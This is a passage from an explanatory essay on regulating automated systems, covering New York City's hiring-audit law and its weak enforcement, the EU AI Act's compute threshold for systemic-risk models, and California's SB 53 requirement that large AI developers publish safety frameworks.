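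*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the scores.

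The study calls this "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such software, has decided the law doesn't apply, or did an audit and hid the result. Researchers can therefore count only the employers that comply.

An employer may save money by hiding a bad audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiffs. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish them, so published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

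The city relied on complaints to find violations, but rejected applicants rarely know that a program was involved, let alone how much weight it had. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 findings on two years of enforcement. When state auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same audits.

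City staff didn't use their workbook for these reviews or consult the city's own technology office. This fits poorly with the theory that bureaucracies fall back on simple measures because they can't handle nuanced ones, since the department handled even the checklist badly despite having access to experts. Neglect or a shortage of staff seems a more likely explanation than an inability to understand expert advice.

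The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their software where appropriate, which is closer to inspection than reading their websites is. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and the law firm was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. The impact ratio hasn't changed, so if employers now take the law more seriously, it will be because they expect someone to check their compliance.

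### Counting operations in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a simple number to decide which AI models deserve close attention. The Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

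A developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The table applies the formula to two invented models and two real ones.

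| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Invented model B | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion in use at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

Models A and B have the same design, and B was trained on twice as much data. B is presumably better, but no one would expect it to go from harmless to a danger to Europe between 16 and 17 trillion training tokens, which is roughly where it crosses the regulatory threshold.

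DeepSeek-V3 shows how a capable model can stay below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which makes training much cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests.

The Act doesn't rely on the number alone. A company above the line has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

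- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on benchmarks, how easily it learns new tasks, how independently it acts and what tools it can use
- its reach, including how many businesses and individuals use it

These criteria form a nuanced metric, so the Act applies a rule first and then a standard. Even the standard contains a shortcut, since the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

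The first route takes much less effort. A company can count the operations used to train its model, and the presumption then applies without any official forming an opinion. To designate a model under the broader criteria, officials have to gather evidence and defend their judgement against a company that knows far more about the model. An official who fears blame will find the first route safer, for the same reason that the education chief preferred test scores. The broader criteria could therefore matter less in practice than on paper, unless the Commission has staff who can use them and superiors who will back those staff.

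A company whose model falls into the group has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are standards again, and companies wanted to know what would satisfy them. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which independent experts had drafted after consulting companies and others. A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and much of the code's safety chapter concerns a written safety framework and reports on each model. The employers Edelman studied had to wait decades for judges to accept their procedures, but the AI Act provides for similar acceptance from the start, although officials see the procedures first. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting a year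 later.

### Whether a crude line is good enough

The best argument for the compute threshold is that no better number is available so early. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it has a model to test, so it can prepare, and a regulator can check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. A benchmark score comes later, and a developer can train a model to raise or lower it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute works well as a first filter for models that need a closer look, but shouldn't by itself determine what safeguards a company needs.

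Suppose developers release 100 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a thorough expert review costs €1 million. Reviewing them all would cost €100 million. If a compute threshold picks out 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, reviewing only those would cost €20 million but leave two dangerous models unreviewed. Reviewing the other 80 would cost another €80 million, or €40 million for each extra dangerous model found. That might well be worth it if a missed model could cause a disaster. But a quick check of those 80 against Annex XIII's criteria, at €50,000 a model, would cost only €4 million and might find one of the two.

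On this view, a crude filter is more acceptable when its mistakes do little harm. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. A threshold that banned every model above it would need to be far more accurate.

Compute is an input, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that its relationship with risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model at the EU's threshold with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations one year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after that. A model can also get better results by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

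Small specialised models are another gap. A model trained only on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen despite needing a tiny fraction of a chatbot's computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by requiring reports above 10²⁶ operations for most models and above 10²³, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its two thresholds show that a rule can become more nuanced without anyone having to judge each case, which is consistent with Kaplow's distinction.

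Developers could also stop training just below the threshold, much as auditors in Gujarat reported readings just below the limit. Leading companies seem less likely to do this, because they would fall behind their competitors if they held back to avoid paperwork. It is more tempting for a company whose model would only just cross the threshold.

Both sides are largely right, and they disagree less than they appear to. Officials can reasonably use the threshold to decide whom to question first, but it is a poor guide to who is safe. It will do harm if they assume that models below it need no attention.

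### California and the company's own promises

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed another, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Most of its duties apply to developers whose models exceed that threshold and whose revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year.

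SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires openness. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require any particular level of safety, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

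Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that leaving such decisions to AI companies breaks with how democracies have handled dangerous technology. They take nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, suggested that nuclear power's risk to any person should be at most about one death per 10,000 people a year. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and the public's representatives should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now both estimate the risks and decide how much to accept.

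Their paper is mainly about military AI, and its argument is too broad to apply to all AI law, since elected legislators chose the thresholds in Europe and California. But those thresholds only determine which developers the law covers, while Starr's figure limits the harm itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but each developer decides how likely a catastrophe must be before the developer has to act.

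A developer that writes its own framework also chooses how precise to make it. It can change the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework promises to delay any model that scores above 60 on a named test, the attorney general can easily prove that the developer broke its promise. If it promises "appropriate measures" where risks are "significant", the attorney general would need experts to show that the measures were inappropriate, and the company's own experts could disagree. Compliance may therefore push AI companies in California towards vague promises instead of the usual simple measures, because vague promises are harder to prove broken. Employers in New York can satisfy the city with a number because no number counts as failing.
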